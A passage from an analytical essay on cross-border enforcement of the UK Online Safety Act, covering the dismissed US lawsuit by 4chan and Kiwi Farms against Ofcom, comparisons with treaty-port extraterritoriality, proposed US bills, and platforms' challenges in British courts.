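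The forums 4chan and Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025. The law firm Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void* lists their arguments, including the American constitutional right to free speech and an objection that Ofcom had emailed its orders instead of sending them through the treaty on legal assistance. On 15 September 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case because Ofcom, as part of the British state, was immune. He wrote that the companies were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

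*4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) explains that the judge did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violated free speech or whether it could collect its fines in America. The companies could raise their objections if Ofcom tried to collect. 4chan's lawyer thinks Ofcom would lose (Byrne, 2026, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*). He quotes Dawes telling the parliamentary committee that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom might have to accept that "we won't be able to recover that money". His title overstates her concession, since she was talking about collecting money and did not say that British law had stopped applying to 4chan.

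The outcome looks surprisingly like the defendant rule. 4chan has to go to a British court to challenge Ofcom's decisions, and Ofcom probably has to go to an American court to collect money from 4chan. But Britain has not given up its law, and 4chan is protected mostly by staying in America. Ofcom can still fine the company and ask a British court to order internet providers to block the site.

The American government's demands come closer to a claim of exemption, because they concern what other states may do in their own markets. If South Korea dropped a platform rule to avoid a tariff, American companies would be free of that rule while serving Koreans in Korea. But the rest of Korean law would still apply to them, and Korean judges would still hear the cases. Washington has asked for weaker or less discriminatory rules, but it has not asked for American judges to hear cases in South Korea.

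Two bills before Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would go further than the treaty-port system did. According to Byrne, whom Tsai quotes, either would remove the immunity of foreign "censors" and let Americans sue them in federal court. In the treaty ports, an American with a claim against a Chinese official had to bring it before Chinese authorities.

Companies with more to lose in Britain have fought Ofcom in the British courts. Meta, TikTok and X challenged its demands for data on how many users had seen harmful content and lost in the High Court in London, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026).
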